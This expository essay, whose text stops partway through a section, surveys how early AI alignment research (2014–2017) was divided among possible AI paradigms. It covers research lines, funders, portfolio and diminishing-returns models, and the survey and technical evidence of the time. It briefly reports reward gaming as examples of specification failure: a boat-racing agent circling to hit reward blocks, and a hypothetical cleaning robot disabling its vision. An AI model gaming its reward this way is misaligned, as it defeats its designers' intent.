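# How early AI alignment research was spread across possible kinds of AI before 2018

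## Alignment research before 2018 and the question of spreading it

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Between 2014 and 2017, a very small field of researchers at a few non-profit institutes, universities and companies tried to do this for future systems with general abilities as good as a person's or better. They had to choose their problems without knowing how engineers would eventually build such systems. Donors and research managers therefore had to decide whether to put their money and people behind the kind of AI that looked most likely, or to cover several kinds and accept that some of the work would turn out to be useless.

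Researchers had not yet settled on a meaning for "alignment." Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, later gave the word a narrower sense in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018): an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant aligned in this sense can still misunderstand an instruction. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) framed the problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. This is a stricter test, because a robot that is trying to do what the user wants can still fail it by misreading its camera. The broader sense suits the years before 2018 better, because researchers then usually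 spoke of "AI safety" and used the term to cover both systems that don't try to do what the user wants and systems that try but fail.

An AI paradigm is a general way of building AI. In hand-designed logical reasoning, programmers write down facts and rules, and the program derives conclusions from them. In deep learning, a neural network contains many adjustable values, and training gradually changes them until the network's outputs fit the examples. If the logical program reaches a bad conclusion, an engineer can trace it to a particular rule and rewrite that rule. A neural network usually has no such rule, so the engineer has to change the training and test again. Proving things about rules may therefore do little to make neural networks safer, and better training procedures don't apply to hand-designed programs because those programs aren't trained.

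Safety researchers disagreed about how much this mattered. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, grouped them by how closely they expected future AI to resemble the AI of the time. If a future general system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, it will probably find cleverer ways to game its reward than current programs do. Researchers should then be able to learn something useful from experiments on current programs. Those who doubt the resemblance have more reason to work from first principles, or to look for other designs that would be safe. Krakovna added that tests on current systems may still yield general lessons even if future systems are different.

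Two of the field's founding documents relied on alignment work carrying over from one kind of AI to others. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discussed only reinforcement learning and supervised learning, which is learning from labelled examples. They acknowledged that other paradigms were possible and said they believed similar problems would arise there. Soares and Fallenstein thought that most alignment work could hardly begin without a working design to study, so they chose problems they expected almost any sufficiently advanced system to face. Neither group could test whether its work would still apply after a change of paradigm.

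### Four lines of research

Most of the technical effort went into four lines of research.

Formal agent theory is mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated one of its problems with a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. Standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows exactly which machine is in the box also knows which chute the ball will come out of. A real reasoner may know exactly how the machine works and still have to guess, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of how to guess well in such cases.

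An assistance game is a model in which a machine helps a person while uncertain about what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to make coffee. The robot learns little from watching the person quickly make a cup. It learns more if the person explains the steps and shows it where the spare coffee is, and if it asks what the steam button does. In the paper's model, the person and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, so both gain from teaching and asking.

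Safety research on deep reinforcement learning dealt with neural networks that learn by trial and error, and with rewards that don't match what the designer intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reported a case from a boat-racing game. As DeepMind (2020) retold it, the program was supposed to finish the race quickly but also earned rewards for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. One response was to let people convey the goal directly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare pairs of short video clips, and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

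Robustness is a learned system's ability to behave well on unusual, shifted or hostile inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person would see no difference, and an image classifier then identified it as a gibbon with high confidence. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) showed the same weakness with physical objects. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier mistake it for a different sign that the attackers had chosen, in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle. OpenAI described such inputs as a concrete safety problem that researchers could address in the short term.

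The four lines of research overlapped. Christiano and colleagues described their method as an assistance game in which the person can act only by stating preferences. Amodei and colleagues put problems from two of the lines on one list. Their imaginary cleaning robot might switch off its vision so that it finds no mess, which is a problem for reinforcement-learning safety, or it might carry habits from an office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous, which is a problem for robustness. Any division of the field's money among the four lines therefore involves some judgement about where a project belongs.

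### Researchers and funders

In 2014 two institutes did almost all alignment work, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000, was the main centre for research on formal agent theory. The Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, mainly studied strategic questions about humanity's future and did limited technical work.

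A university centre and three AI laboratories then joined them. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook and of the coffee paper, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, worked mainly on deep reinforcement learning and built a safety team. OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory backed by Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and its staff did safety research alongside general AI research. Google Brain, Google's own deep-learning group, employed three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*.

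These teams were small. AI Impacts put MIRI at seven research fellows at the end of 2016 and DeepMind at the equivalent of three to four full-time safety researchers, with OpenAI and Google Brain at 0.5 to 1.5. The company figures are based on anecdotal information about hiring, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

Two funders recur throughout the period. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, ran a grant competition for AI safety research with money from Musk. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017 and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By its own account, it first supported AI safety in 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

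### From *Superintelligence* to the end of 2017

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought AI alignment to a wide audience. It argued that machines far more capable than humans might pursue goals that are disastrous for humans. Most of the dates below come from *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July–September 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
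| December 2014 | MIRI publishes its technical agenda |
| January 2015 | FLI holds a conference in Puerto Rico; an open letter calls for research on "robust and beneficial" AI |
| July 2015 | FLI announces its first grants |
| December 2015 | OpenAI's founders announce the laboratory |
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues release *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| August 2016 | The Center for Human-Compatible AI opens with a grant from Open Philanthropy |
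| January 2017 | FLI holds the Asilomar conference, which produces 23 principles for AI |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million |
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind researchers release their joint paper on learning from human preferences |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants MIRI $3.75 million over three years |

The field became more varied over these years. AI Impacts called the research of 2014 "not very diverse" and noted that MIRI's agenda placed little emphasis on deep learning; by 2016 it counted more than 50 organisations with explicit AI safety programmes. MIRI also broadened its work. According to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute renamed that agenda "Agent Foundations" in July 2016 to distinguish it from a second one it would pursue in parallel. Still, the number of organisations is weak evidence of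 variety in the kinds of AI considered, since fifty groups can all make the same assumption about what future AI will be like.

None of the four lines of research centred on large language models, which later became the leading kind of AI. These are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text from enormous collections of writing. OpenAI presented GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and its release of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off a race among companies. Large language models belong to deep learning, but they do not acquire most of their knowledge by trial and error in a game or a simulated body, the kind of learning on which much of the safety work of 2016 and 2017 was based. Whether the field had focused on the right paradigm therefore depends partly on how narrowly one defines a paradigm.

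### Judging a bet by what people could know

A portfolio is how one funder, or the whole field, divides money and people among lines of research. A hedge is a line of research that someone supports because it would be useful if the favoured paradigm turned out to be wrong. A portfolio can include many projects without including a hedge. A donor who pays for ten projects on deep reinforcement learning has ten chances of success, but little protection if future AI works on some other principle.

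Krakovna was already urging the field to hedge its bets in August 2017. She considered a research direction worthwhile if it helped to cover the range of reasonable assumptions. She acknowledged that MIRI's research was somewhat controversial, but defended it on the grounds that no other group worked from the same combination of assumptions. The gaps she named included AI systems made of many separately trained parts, and less popular learning algorithms such as evolution strategies, which improve a program by trying random variations.

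She gives a reason to spread money but doesn't say how much to spread. She also doesn't say how probable an assumption must be to justify assigning a researcher to it, or how much the favoured line of research loses when that researcher works on something else. The largest team had seven research fellows, so the loss could be considerable.

Whether the spread of alignment research from 2014 to 2017 was sensible at the time depends only on evidence available by 31 December 2017. The later success of large language models therefore cannot count for or against anyone. A later document can still help where it only describes an earlier event, as DeepMind's 2020 account of the boat race does.

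This rule exists because a bad outcome does not prove that the decision was bad. A funder in 2015 might have had good grounds for giving one paradigm a 70% chance and another 30%, and put a fifth of the budget into work that would be useful only under the second. There was a 70% chance that this work would turn out to be useless, but funding it could still have been a good decision if it would have been valuable enough under the second paradigm. Equally, staking the whole budget on the less likely paradigm would not become a good decision just because that paradigm arrived.

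The rule is to judge a funder by what a careful person could have found out at the time, so it does not excuse overlooking published evidence. A long record of failed bets would also matter, because it would suggest that the funder's probability estimates were poor. But there is nothing close to a long record of bets on which paradigm would lead to advanced AI.

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged in 2014 that by starting early they risked doing work that would turn out to be irrelevant, but they thought that making no preparations at all was riskier. Their reasoning answers critics who fault the work merely for going unused, but it does not settle how much of a small field's money should have gone to work that might prove irrelevant.

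## When it pays to spread research money over several kinds of AI

An investor who owns shares in a single company can lose everything if it fails. Buying shares in many companies makes the result steadier, and if they all have the same expected return, it does so without lowering that return. Investors value steadiness because money matters less to people the more of it they have, so losing half their savings would hurt them more than gaining the same amount would help.

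That reason does not directly apply to a funder who wants to do the most expected good. Suppose one grant would certainly lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, while another has a 50% chance of lowering it by two points and otherwise does nothing. Both grants have the same expected benefit, so this funder has no reason to prefer the certain one.

In *Parallel Experimentation and Evolutionary Analogies*, Ellerman (2003) imagined how someone who favours concentrating on one project would distinguish research from betting: "Horses do not run faster if more money is bet on them." A research project may well go faster with more money, which can be a reason to put everything into the best one.

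A funder can still have good reasons to spread its money across several kinds of AI. Extra money may achieve less as a line of research grows, early work may show which line deserves more funding, and other funders may have neglected a promising line.

### The proportional rule

Suppose a funder has $10m and thinks there is a 70% chance that advanced AI will consist of neural networks and a 30% chance that it will work by hand-designed logical reasoning. (These figures are illustrative, not an estimate of what people could defend by 2017.) Research on either kind of AI helps only if that kind arrives.

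If every extra million does the same amount of good, the funder should spend everything on the research most likely to be useful. A million for network research has a 70% chance of being useful, and a million for logic research has a 30% chance. Spending all $10m on network research is therefore worth 7 units of expected good, compared with 5.8 for spending $7m on network research and $3m on logic research.

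The answer changes if returns diminish. Returns are logarithmic when each doubling of the money adds the same benefit, so that going from $1m to $2m helps as much as going from $4m to $8m. The good that an extra dollar does is then proportional to 1/x, where x is the amount the line already has. Let x₁ be the millions for network research and x₂ the millions for logic research. The funder wants the largest possible value of

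0.7 log x₁ + 0.3 log x₂, where x₁ + x₂ = 10.

At the best split, an extra dollar has the same expected value in both lines, since otherwise moving money between them would help. So 0.7/x₁ = 0.3/x₂, which gives $7m for network research and $3m for logic research. The same argument works for any number of lines. If line i helps only in world i, which has probability pᵢ, maximising the sum of pᵢ log xᵢ makes pᵢ/xᵢ equal for every line, so each line's share of the budget equals the probability of its world.

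The funder in this calculation is indifferent to risk. It gives logic research $3m only because that last $3m would have added so little to network research.

If a dollar does more good in one world than in another, the funder should multiply each world's probability by the good a dollar would do there. Suppose logic research would do twice as much good per dollar in its own world. Its weight doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 while the other line's stays at 0.7, so logic research gets $4.6m and the other line gets $5.4m. The calculation also changes if a line has spillover, meaning that it stays useful when a different kind of AI arrives.

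Moderate mistakes about the probabilities are not very costly. If the right probabilities are 70% for neural networks and 30% for logic, a funder who assumes 50/50 and splits the $10m evenly does as much good as a well-informed funder with about $9.2m. A funder who assumes 90/10, and so gives logic research only $1m, does as much good as a well-informed funder with about $8.6m. Both estimates are off by 20 percentage points, but concentrating too much costs nearly twice as much as spreading too much.

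### Are returns logarithmic?

Owen Cotton-Barratt made the main argument for logarithmic returns that funders could have read at the time. His *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014) introduced a series of essays on how to compare research projects with other uses of money. In *Areas of endeavour*, he considered a field with many separate problems, some of them thousands of times harder than others. Suppose each tenfold range of difficulty contains about the same number of problems, and the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. If researchers start with the easiest problems, each new batch costs ten times as much as the last for the same benefit, so total benefit grows logarithmically with spending.

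Researchers don't usually know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also worked out what happens if they divide their effort equally among all the unsolved ones. He took 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. If returns were logarithmic, doubling total spending from 1,000 to 2,000 units would halve the value of extra money, but the value fell only by a factor of 1.4. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the predicted factor of 2.

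Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, compared the prediction with data that included drug approvals. Medicine shows steeply diminishing returns. According to Scannell, writing for the OECD, the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. The Incidental Economist's *Are scientific advances getting harder to achieve?* reported that US approvals of new drugs stayed roughly constant each year while the number of researchers grew. Logarithmic returns would produce that pattern if total effort grew by a steady percentage each year. But a huge, mature industry is weak evidence about the first $10m in a new field, and Cotton-Barratt warned that the approximation can fail near a field's beginning.

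He also excluded fields where one discovery matters far more than all the others. Alignment could be such a field, if a single method turned out to make advanced AI safe. He argued that the expected benefit of work on a single problem of unknown difficulty still often grows roughly logarithmically, even though the actual benefit comes all at once.

A more general formula shows how much depends on the curve. Let the value of an extra dollar fall in proportion to 1/x^η, where η is 0 for constant returns and 1 for logarithmic returns. Each line should then get money in proportion to its probability raised to the power 1/η. For the $10m budget and the 70/30 probabilities, the best splits are:

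| How fast returns diminish | Network research | Logic research |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (η = 0) | $10m | $0 |
| Slowly (η = 0.375) | $9.1m | $0.9m |
| Logarithmically (η = 1) | $7m | $3m |
| Faster (η = 2) | $6m | $4m |

The value 0.375 comes from a later source. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy used it in 2021 to model the returns to GiveWell's spending, but treated its own grantmaking as logarithmic by default. GiveWell's recommended charities can often repeat the same work for more people, so their returns should diminish more slowly than those of research. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt still leaned towards his own model for the difficulty of finding breakthroughs. He was less sure about research funding, because a funder can always find plenty of mediocre projects.

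### Minimum team sizes

The logarithmic formula goes wrong when a line of research has almost no money. The logarithm falls without limit as funding approaches zero, so the formula gives some money to every conceivable kind of AI, however unlikely. A kind with a 1% chance would get $100,000 of the $10m, which may be too little to achieve anything.

Suppose a viable team costs at least $4m. The $3m for logic research is then useless, and the funder has to choose between giving all $10m to network research and giving $6m to networks and $4m to logic. Comparing these options requires a curve that starts at zero, such as log(1 + x), with x in millions. On that curve, the $6m and $4m split is worth 1.85, network research alone 1.68, and the original split 1.46. Funding only network research is best if the probability of neural networks is above about 78%. When teams have a minimum size, therefore,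 a funder should either give the second approach enough for a viable team or not fund it at all.

A small field may have reason to concentrate even without a minimum. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule, either with X-ray photographs or by guesswork and model building. Each method has a maximum chance of success, which it approaches as more people join, and at most one of the methods can work. Suppose there are 20 chemists, and the maximum chances are 60% for X-rays and 30% for models. If each extra chemist closes about a tenth of a method's remaining gap to its maximum, the best split under Kitcher's formula is 13 chemists on X-rays and 7 on models. Their combined chance of success is 59%, against 52% if all 20 use X-rays. If each chemist closes only 3% of the gap, all 20 should use X-rays, because even the twentieth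 adds more there than on models. Under logarithmic returns, the best percentage split is the same for a small field and a large one, but on Kitcher's curve a small field has less reason to split.

He also considered methods that yield little progress until enough people work on them. The community should split if fewer than half of its workers are enough to exhaust a method's potential, but everyone should work on the more promising method if the whole workforce is barely enough for one. The alignment field of 2014 to 2017 was so small that it may have been close to the second case for some kinds of work.

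### Trying several lines to learn which works

Diminishing returns would justify spreading research money even if nobody learned anything from the early work. In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, developed a separate argument based on learning. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended running several projects side by side when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes for little money compared with the cost of the whole system.

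Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through an example from Nelson's 1961 paper on the subject. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10m, takes 20 months and reveals whether its design is good or poor. A good design, which has a 40% chance, needs another $50m and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100m and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90m and 58 months. With two, there is a 64% chance that at least one design is good, and the expected total falls to $88m and 50.8 months. A third raises the expected cost but shortens the expected time further, and Nelson found it worth building if each month of delay costs $1m.

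Scherer objected that Nelson had left out the option of trying designs one after another. If the Air Force builds up to three prototypes in turn and stops at the first good one, the expected cost drops to $80.4m, but the work takes 65.7 months. The main advantage of working in parallel is therefore speed, which matters a great deal in alignment if safety methods have to be ready before advanced AI arrives, but much less to someone who expects advanced AI to take many decades.

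The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how unreliable early rankings can be. By Scherer's account, the ranking of the main methods of producing material for the bomb changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Experts ranked centrifuges among the best in December 1941, but the project cancelled its centrifuge plant in November 1942. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, adds that managers could also combine approaches instead of picking one. Scientists had identified seven ways of separating uranium in 1941, and the project eventually combined three of them to make the material for the Hiroshima bomb. Lines of alignment research can sometimes be combined too. For example, Christiano and colleagues trained a deep reinforcement learner in what they described as an assistance game.

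Learning can even be a reason to start with the less promising option. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) gives the example of an organisation that wants a cheaper way to make a product and can develop either or both of two technologies. Alpha costs 15 and will save either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. After allowing for interest, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha, because the organisation can avoid paying for alpha if omega succeeds and can still develop it if omega fails.

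Weitzman's general rule ranks each option by its "reservation price", the guaranteed payoff that would leave the searcher indifferent between accepting it and trying the option. His formula gives about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. A small chance of a very high payoff raises the reservation price, which does not depend on how bad the bad outcomes are.

Weitzman acknowledged that his rule does not cover projects running in parallel, or cases where the results of one project reveal something about another. It also assumes that finishing a project reveals its payoff. A researcher in 2015 could find out whether a proof worked or a simulated robot learned its task, but neither result would show what kind of AI engineers would eventually build. Funders would learn that from AI research as a whole, whether or not they had hedged. Small early grants were therefore better for finding out which lines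 of research could make progress than for finding out which would be needed. They could also sustain a team that a funder could expand quickly once it was clear what kind of AI engineers would build.

### What other funders already pay for

The split of $7m and $3m is right for a funder who pays for everything. The right split can be very different when others also fund the field, because of replaceability, meaning how far they would have paid for the same work anyway. Suppose others already spend $8m on network research and $1m on logic research, and a new funder has $3m. The field will then have $12m. Under the proportional rule, $8.4m of that should go to network research and $3.6m to logic research, so the new funder should give $0.4m to network research and $2.6m to logic research.

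Almost 87% of the new money goes to the less likely kind of AI, even though the funder agrees that neural networks are more likely. If the funder ignored everyone else's spending and split the $3m 70/30, the totals would be $10.1m for network research and $1.9m for logic research. Under logarithmic returns, that mistake would do as much harm as losing about $0.7m, nearly a quarter of the grant. If others had instead spent $9m on network research and $1m on logic research, network research would already have more than its share, and a new funder with $2m should give all of it to logic research.

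The simplest model in Cotton-Barratt's essays makes the value of an extra dollar inversely proportional to the total spent on the problem so far, including past grants. When he added other funders, he assumed that they would not change their plans in response to a grant. He pointed out that a grant could in fact attract donors by showing that a line of research is worthwhile, or drive them away by leaving less for them to do. If the $2.6m grant led the existing donors to move their $1m from logic research to network research, logic research would gain only $1.6m.

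The calculation also requires knowing what others spend, which was hard to find out. AI Impacts, for example, could estimate the number of safety staff at the companies only to an order of magnitude.

### Specialised groups in a diversified field

The proportional rule applies to the field's total spending, and an organisation that divides its own budget the same way can waste money. Suppose two institutes have $10m each, with the same 70/30 probabilities and the same $4m minimum for a viable team. If both follow the rule, each has a $3m logic team that is too small to work, and the field wastes $6m. If one institute instead spends everything on networks, and the other spends $4m on networks and $6m on logic, the totals are still $14m and $6m, and every team is viable. The field can therefore be well hedged even if some institutes work on only one kind of AI.

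Specialisation doesn't guarantee a spread, though, because everyone may choose the same speciality. In Kitcher's story, each chemist rationally picks X-rays as the more promising method. They have not found the structure, because they could only have found it by model building.

A neighbouring country does better because its chemists want a prize. Everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, so a crowded method becomes less attractive and some chemists switch to the other one. When methods respond quickly to extra workers, the chemists divide roughly in proportion to the methods' chances of success, so a method that is twice as promising gets about twice as many people. They end up following the proportional rule without a planner. This can fail when a method needs a critical mass, because one person who switches alone achieves nothing. Kitcher's remedy was a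 laboratory director who can move a whole team at once, and a funder who pays for a complete team can do the same.

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, were less optimistic about competition. They concluded that competing researchers choose projects that are too similar. In their model, two rivals pursue the same goal, and society benefits only from the better result. Suppose each project has a 50% chance of success. If the projects always succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success is 50%, and if they are independent, it is 75%. Even a funder who is indifferent to risk should therefore prefer projects that fail for different reasons, unless making them more different costs too much or there are large gains from working on a single project. The rivals have less reason to differ, because when one tries something unusual, the other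 becomes more likely to succeed where the first fails, which benefits society but not the one who tried it.

Stubborn researchers can correct some of this. Kitcher's example is Alexander du Toit, a geologist who kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical calculations seemed to rule it out. Kitcher thought geology was better off with a few such people, even if the evidence of the time was against them. But a field cannot count on having the right number of them in the right places. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argued that institutions inside and outside science also affect how researchers divide their efforts. In a field as small as alignment research, one large grant-maker could change the division substantially by looking at the totals and funding what was missing.

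## What was known by 2017 about which kind of AI would come first

A funder who follows the proportional rule needs to estimate how likely each kind of AI is to come first. Neither of the best-known survey teams of the period asked researchers for these probabilities. A careful funder could still have learned something from a survey question about promising research approaches, from technical results between 2012 and 2017, and from public debate on the question.

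### The candidates

Six kinds of AI cover most of what people had in mind:

- Deep learning, scaled up. Larger neural networks, with more data and computing power and perhaps a few new ideas, would become generally capable. Safety researchers usually imagined an agent that learns by reinforcement.
- Hand-designed or logic-based systems. Programmers would write the rules.
- Probabilistic and hybrid systems. These would reason explicitly about uncertain causes, or would join neural networks to hand-built parts such as a planner.
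- Brain emulation and brain-like designs. Engineers would simulate a scanned brain, or copy the brain's algorithms.
- Collections of narrow services. Many specialised programs would together do most human work, although none of them could do it alone.
- Systems trained on text. A neural network would pick up general knowledge by learning to predict writing.

The boundaries are loose. A network that learns from text is also a deep-learning system, for instance.

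Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) described a disagreement about how many algorithms advanced AI would need. Many of the people Karnofsky spoke to assumed that each human skill needs its own algorithm, so AI would advance through a very large number of specialised insights. That would make hybrids and collections of narrow services look likely. Others suspected that the brain reuses a few algorithms, so a few general methods might be enough, in which case deep learning was the obvious candidate by 2016. Karnofsky thought the state of neuroscience and AI research was compatible with either view, though recent progress had given more support to general methods.

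In *MIRI's Approach*, the institute explained that it concentrated on newly written software partly because someone would probably work out the brain's algorithms, and use them in a program, before anyone managed a full brain emulation. The institute still thought it quite plausible that the first superintelligent systems would not be software that people had designed.

### What researchers told the surveys

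In the survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom included a question about which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that matches or beats an ordinary person in most professions. Respondents could choose any number of the 17 options. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they sent the questionnaire to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people who had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied.

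| Research approach | Share of respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| A method that nobody yet knew | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Bayesian nets (a probabilistic method) | 2.6% |

These shares can't be read as probabilities, because the average respondent chose nearly five options, and someone who chose neural networks may have meant that they would be the main route or only a useful part. The list also mixed methods with resources such as faster hardware (chosen by 37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%), both of which help deep learning. Müller and Bostrom attached little significance to the options. They included the question partly to make respondents think about what such a machine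 would require before asking them when it would arrive.

The sample was also unusual, since two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts. The only significant difference Müller and Bostrom found between the groups was on brain emulation, which was chosen by 46% of the AGI group and none of the most-cited authors. A funder reading these results could reasonably have concluded that neural networks were one serious candidate among several, with about twice as much support as logic, and that many researchers were open to a method nobody had thought of.

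In May and June 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 replied. On average, they gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within nine years, and a 50% chance that this would happen within 45 years. The survey covered dates, 32 milestones, social effects and safety, but not which paradigm would produce such machines.

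The forecast dates are still relevant to which kind of AI comes first, because if advanced AI arrives soon, engineers will have had little time to replace the methods they already use. An early arrival therefore makes deep learning more likely. But the dates depended heavily on how Grace and colleagues worded the question. The 50% date was 45 years away for the original question, but 122 years away when they asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, which is logically much the same question. Respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia gave 30 years for the original question, compared with 74 for those who had studied in North America.

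Walsh's broader survey gave a median date of 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, close to the 2057 that Grace and colleagues found. This is some evidence that machine-learning researchers were not too hopeful about their own field. Grace and colleagues cautioned that groups of experts might still disagree about things other than dates, and the choice of paradigm is an obvious example. Karnofsky had a more basic doubt, because he believed that most people answering such surveys gave off-the-cuff guesses without breaking the problem into parts. If a few approaches turned out to be very general, an average would also give no extra weight to the people working on them.

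### Technical results from ImageNet to AlphaZero

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its annual contest, a program makes five guesses about what a photograph shows and fails if none is right. According to Karnofsky, a deep neural network beat the previous year's best error rate by 9.4 percentage points in 2012, when the usual improvement was about 3. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained person's 5.1%. Speech recognition improved similarly. On a standard set of recorded conversations, neural networks cut the transcription error rate from about 24% to 16% in 2011, and later networks cut it to about 8% by 2015.

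One general method had overtaken years of specialised engineering on two different problems, which was evidence against the view that every skill needs its own algorithm. But both systems only labelled their inputs. They didn't plan or pursue anything, so they gave little indication of whether deep learning could produce a capable agent.

DeepMind's Atari program supplied some of that evidence. It learned to play dozens of video games by reinforcement, using only the screen image and the score, and DeepMind did not retune it for each game. The 2015 version beat professional game testers at 47% of the games, according to Grace and colleagues, but it needed hundreds of hours of play and had trouble with games that require planning, such as Frostbite. The result made it natural to picture advanced AI as a reinforcement-learning agent. It did not show that such an agent could learn as quickly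 as a person, or use in one game what it had learned in another.

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. MIRI argued in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that AlphaGo contained no large conceptual advance, and was surprised by how few obstacles existing techniques met when DeepMind applied them on a larger scale. MIRI therefore lowered its estimate of how many breakthroughs AI still needed to rival people in other areas. Karnofsky was more cautious about drawing conclusions from the win, because DeepMind had spent so much on staff and hardware that it may not have been surprising.

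AlphaGo was also weaker evidence for pure deep learning than it seemed. Its neural networks suggested moves and judged positions, but a hand-written search procedure explored the possible continuations, so supporters of hybrid systems could fairly have claimed it as a success. AlphaGo had also probably played about a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed expected it to take another 17.6 years for a program to beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as those players had.

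Sceptics therefore had a respectable case in early 2017. The Future of Life Institute's *MIRI February 2017 newsletter* (2017) listed two sceptics. The data scientist Sarah Constantin argued that deep learning had broken with the earlier trend in image and speech recognition, but not in strategy games or language. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US Department of Defense, saw no sign of a revolution in general AI comparable to the one in narrow AI.

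Two results in language followed within months. In April 2017 OpenAI researchers described a network trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units, soon known as the "sentiment neuron", turned out to track whether a review was favourable, although the researchers had given the network no labels for this. In June researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that processes all the words of a passage in parallel instead of one after another, and so learns from large amounts of text much faster. Developers later used it to build large language models.

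The sentiment neuron showed that a network can learn a useful concept just by predicting text. But telling praise from complaint is a small part of understanding language, and the network did worse on text that didn't resemble reviews. Google presented the transformer mainly as a better way to translate. Neither result gave funders in 2017 much reason to expect that training on text alone would produce general abilities.

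AlphaZero appeared in December 2017. The Future of Life Institute described it as a generalisation of AlphaGo that quickly became superhuman at chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind gave it the rules and let it play against itself, without any human games. Until then, the strongest chess programs had relied on knowledge that experts and programmers had refined over decades, so AlphaZero clearly beat hand-designed methods at a game where they had been strong. It still used a search procedure written by programmers, and it needed exact rules and a definite winner, which most human work lacks. It came too late to affect more than a few of the period's grants.

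### The case for working on prosaic AI

In November 2016, Paul Christiano made the most careful argument of the period for focusing alignment research on existing methods. He called AI "prosaic" if people could build it with known techniques and without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works.

He began by claiming that prosaic AI is possible. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and thought that over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with a lot of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that require understanding how to think. He put the chance that people would build it at more than 10%.

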